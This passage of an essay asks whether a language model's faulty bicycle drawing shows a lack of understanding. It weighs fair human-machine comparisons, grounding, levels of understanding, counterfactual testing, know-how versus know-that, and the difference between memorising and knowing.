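This distinction can be used to excuse any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand be independent of the ability being tested. Under this rule, the difficulty of drawing in SVG may excuse the gaps in DeepSeek's bicycle, but it is a poor excuse for Sonnet 5's drawing, because deciding which tubes belong at the front hub is part of knowing how a bicycle works.

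Researchers don't always agree on which demands are independent. Models once did well on letter-sequence puzzles but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version required counting positions, which the models were bad at. People also have to keep track of positions in the shuffled alphabet, but they can look back at it.

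The same standard should apply to people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the habit of dismissing people's slips while counting models' slips against them. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word *anthropofabulation* for judging other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do. The first premise of the argument from error is a good example, since whoever proposed it probably never tested it by asking a large group of people to draw a bicycle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a single success does not establish an ability either.

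### Firestone's conditions for a fair comparison

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, although a single experiment need not use them all.

Researchers can test machines under human limits. A tiny change that people don't notice may make a network label a photograph of a cat as a dog. When one team made networks view pictures through a model of the human retina, it took a larger change to fool them, and people who saw the altered photograph briefly also tended to call the cat a dog. A bicycle test could impose similar limits by giving a model Lawson's incomplete sketch, one attempt and a few minutes to think.

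Researchers can also test people under the same limits as a machine. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance. In a similar test with bicycles, people could dictate the coordinates of every tube without seeing the result. They would probably leave gaps between the frame and the wheels too.

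A fair comparison of people and models sometimes requires different materials for each. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops sharply. Neural networks' accuracy declined only gradually in the first tests, which used pieces chosen to suit people. When researchers chose pieces to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too. A fair bicycle-drawing test might therefore let people use a pencil and let models write code and inspect the rendered picture.

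Some differences between people and models remain even when the test is fair. Nine image-recognition networks could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and Firestone could not attribute this failure to any unfairness in the test. Similarly, if a model had all this help and still attached the frame to the front hub, we could reasonably conclude that the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

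These conditions help show whether people and machines share an ability, but whether that ability amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is.

### Contact with the world

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when an islander facing a bear asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful reply, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object.

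On this view, if Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned from text alone, neither would understand bicycles, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro drew one correctly. Since this conclusion does not depend on whether the drawing is correct, the view does not support the argument from error.

It is also unclear whether the view applies to Sonnet 5, which can take pictures as input. Bender and Koller argued only about text and left open whether other kinds of data could supply meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues dispute a related argument, that models cannot reason because they only learn to predict text. They reply that some predictions call for reasoning. A model may need some logic to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", and learning to predict text does not prevent it from acquiring that logic.

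Contact with bicycles is clearly not sufficient for functional knowledge either, as the errors of Lawson's participants show.

### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in 2023 that LLMs might have a kind of understanding that differs from people's and suits different problems. If so, the yes-or-no question of whether a model understands bicycles is too crude.

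Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose three levels, each based on how a network organises information:

| Level | What the network has learned | Example for a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | To connect different appearances of one thing | The word "bicycle", a photograph and a sketch all activate the same internal feature |
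| State of the world | Facts that link features, and how they change | The chain runs to the rear wheel, unless it has come off |
| Principled | A compact rule that replaces many memorised facts | A wheel that steers must be able to pivot, whatever the frame looks like |

Sonnet 5 probably has conceptual understanding, since it turned the word "bicycle" into a recognisable picture. The tubes at the front hub suggest that it either lacked the principle or did not apply it. The drawing can't show which, because the levels of understanding concern what happens inside the network, and nobody has published a study of how Sonnet 5 represents bicycles internally.

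A critic could object that the lowest level is too easy to reach. A program that only sorts photographs into bicycles and cars might have an internal feature for bicycles, but few people would say it understands them. The three levels are still useful because they make the disagreement more precise. Someone who denies that Sonnet 5 understands bicycles may mean only that it lacks the principle.

### Answering what-if questions

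The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. By this standard, someone who understands a bicycle can answer what-if questions about it.

Sonnet 5's drawing is at best indirect evidence of how the model would answer a few such questions. It suggests that the model would be wrong about steering and about what drives the rear wheel, but nobody asked it. On this account, whether the model understands the object is still an open question, which a researcher could settle by asking it those questions.

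*Understanding Understanding* (2024) goes further and defines understanding a subject as being able to answer the questions about it satisfactorily. Since there are usually too many questions to ask, the paper examines how large a sample a tester needs. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an idea. If a tester picks *n* questions at random, the chance that the score on the sample differs from the true score by more than ε is at most

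2 × exp(−2nε²)

To keep this chance at or below 5% with a margin of five percentage points, the tester needs 738 questions. One drawing covers far fewer, and they are not a random sample. A good explanation can cover many questions at once. Someone who explains why a wheel must pivot to steer has in effect answered a question about every frame that stops the wheel from pivoting.

One weakness of this definition is that it depends on who chooses the questions. A list taken from a repair manual would favour a system that had memorised the manual. Bender and Koller's supporters might also say that two systems could give the same answers and only one of them understand, which this definition rules out.

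### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is true. He argued that skill cannot consist in consulting rules, because one can consult a rule well or badly, so doing that would require another rule, and so on without end.

Many of Lawson's non-experts knew how to ride a bicycle but did not know that its chain runs from the pedals to the rear wheel. This drawing shows that Sonnet 5 did not reliably know how to draw a working bicycle, but it may still know that the front wheel has to turn. Under Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that, the drawing is evidence about a skill, and the argument from error wrongly treats it as evidence about factual knowledge.

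The phrase "knowing how a bicycle works" can cause confusion because it mostly refers to facts about the mechanism, which in Ryle's terms is knowing that, not knowing how. Some philosophers reject a sharp division between the two and argue that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact about a way to do it. If they are right, a failed drawing does reveal a missing fact, but that fact may be about SVG rather than bicycles.

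### Coherent explanations without grounding

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested whether a model's actions and explanations go together. In one task, an LLM chose among 12 compiler instructions to make a program run faster, but it could see only indirect measurements of the hardware's activity. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network and could observe the training directly. At each step, it chose a change and explained why the change should help.

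| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that fitted the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting a network's training | 60% | 90% |

In one run of the first task, the program became about 1.3% faster. The model's explanation was that the processor would fetch data from slow memory less often, but the measured rate of these fetches hardly changed. In the second task, the model worked out that a new training method had made the network unstable, but its remedy raised the network's error from 0.77 to 1.17.

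Chacón Sartori argues that understanding requires an explanation that is consistent, fits the facts, and results in the action. Sonnet 5's description of its drawing meets only the first requirement. It describes the pelican as if it were pedalling and steering, which is consistent but does not fit a bicycle with no chain and a fixed front wheel.

The experiment supports the claim that good actions and good explanations don't always occur together. It is weaker evidence that models' actions don't result from their explanations, because the percentages only measure how often each was right. A doctor can base a treatment on a correct diagnosis and still choose one that fails. Some of the wrong explanations in the first task are unsurprising, because neither the model nor an engineer could have identified the real causes from the measurements. The two tasks also differed in other ways, such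 as the number of options.

A direct test would be to change the explanation and check whether the action changes too. For example, a researcher could edit a model's plan for a bicycle to say that the pedals drive the front wheel, then let the model finish the drawing. If the chain still ran to the rear wheel, the plan would not have guided that part of the drawing.

### What a flawless drawing would show

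The opposite argument is that a system without understanding could not draw a perfect bicycle, so a model that draws one must understand it. Lawson's numbers suggest that this inference is weaker than the argument from error, at least for people. In the room with 100 experts and 100 non-experts, about 91 experts and 56 of the others would make no drawing error. The chance that a drawing without an error came from an expert is

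91 ÷ (91 + 56) ≈ 62%

A faulty drawing lowers the chance from 50% to 17%, while a correct one raises it only to 62%. A correct drawing is even less informative when the drawer can copy, since non-experts who could see a real bicycle did about as well as the experts.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't depicting anyone. A model could also draw one good bicycle by luck, but luck wouldn't explain why it draws good bicycles every time.

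That explanation could come from memory. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent but only looks up its replies, having stored a suitable one for every possible conversation. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that even for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the machine would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Choi therefore proposes a test by which a system memorises if it has to grow to produce more correct outputs, and knows if it can produce an unlimited number of them at a fixed size.

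Success on all 48 of Castillo's combinations of animals and vehicles would be evidence that a system combines eight stored animals with six stored vehicles, rather than storing 48 pictures. It would not show that the system knows how a bicycle's parts affect each other, because the same stored bicycle would serve for all eight riders. Ten independent changes to the bicycle, such as a second saddle or a chain on the left, would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different machines. A system that knew how each change affects the other parts would not need to store a drawing of every machine.

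Even that would not be conclusive. A short program with the right formulas can draw correct bicycle frames in any number of sizes, so it arguably meets Choi's condition for knowing how to draw them. But it cannot work out what would happen to the rider if the chain came off.
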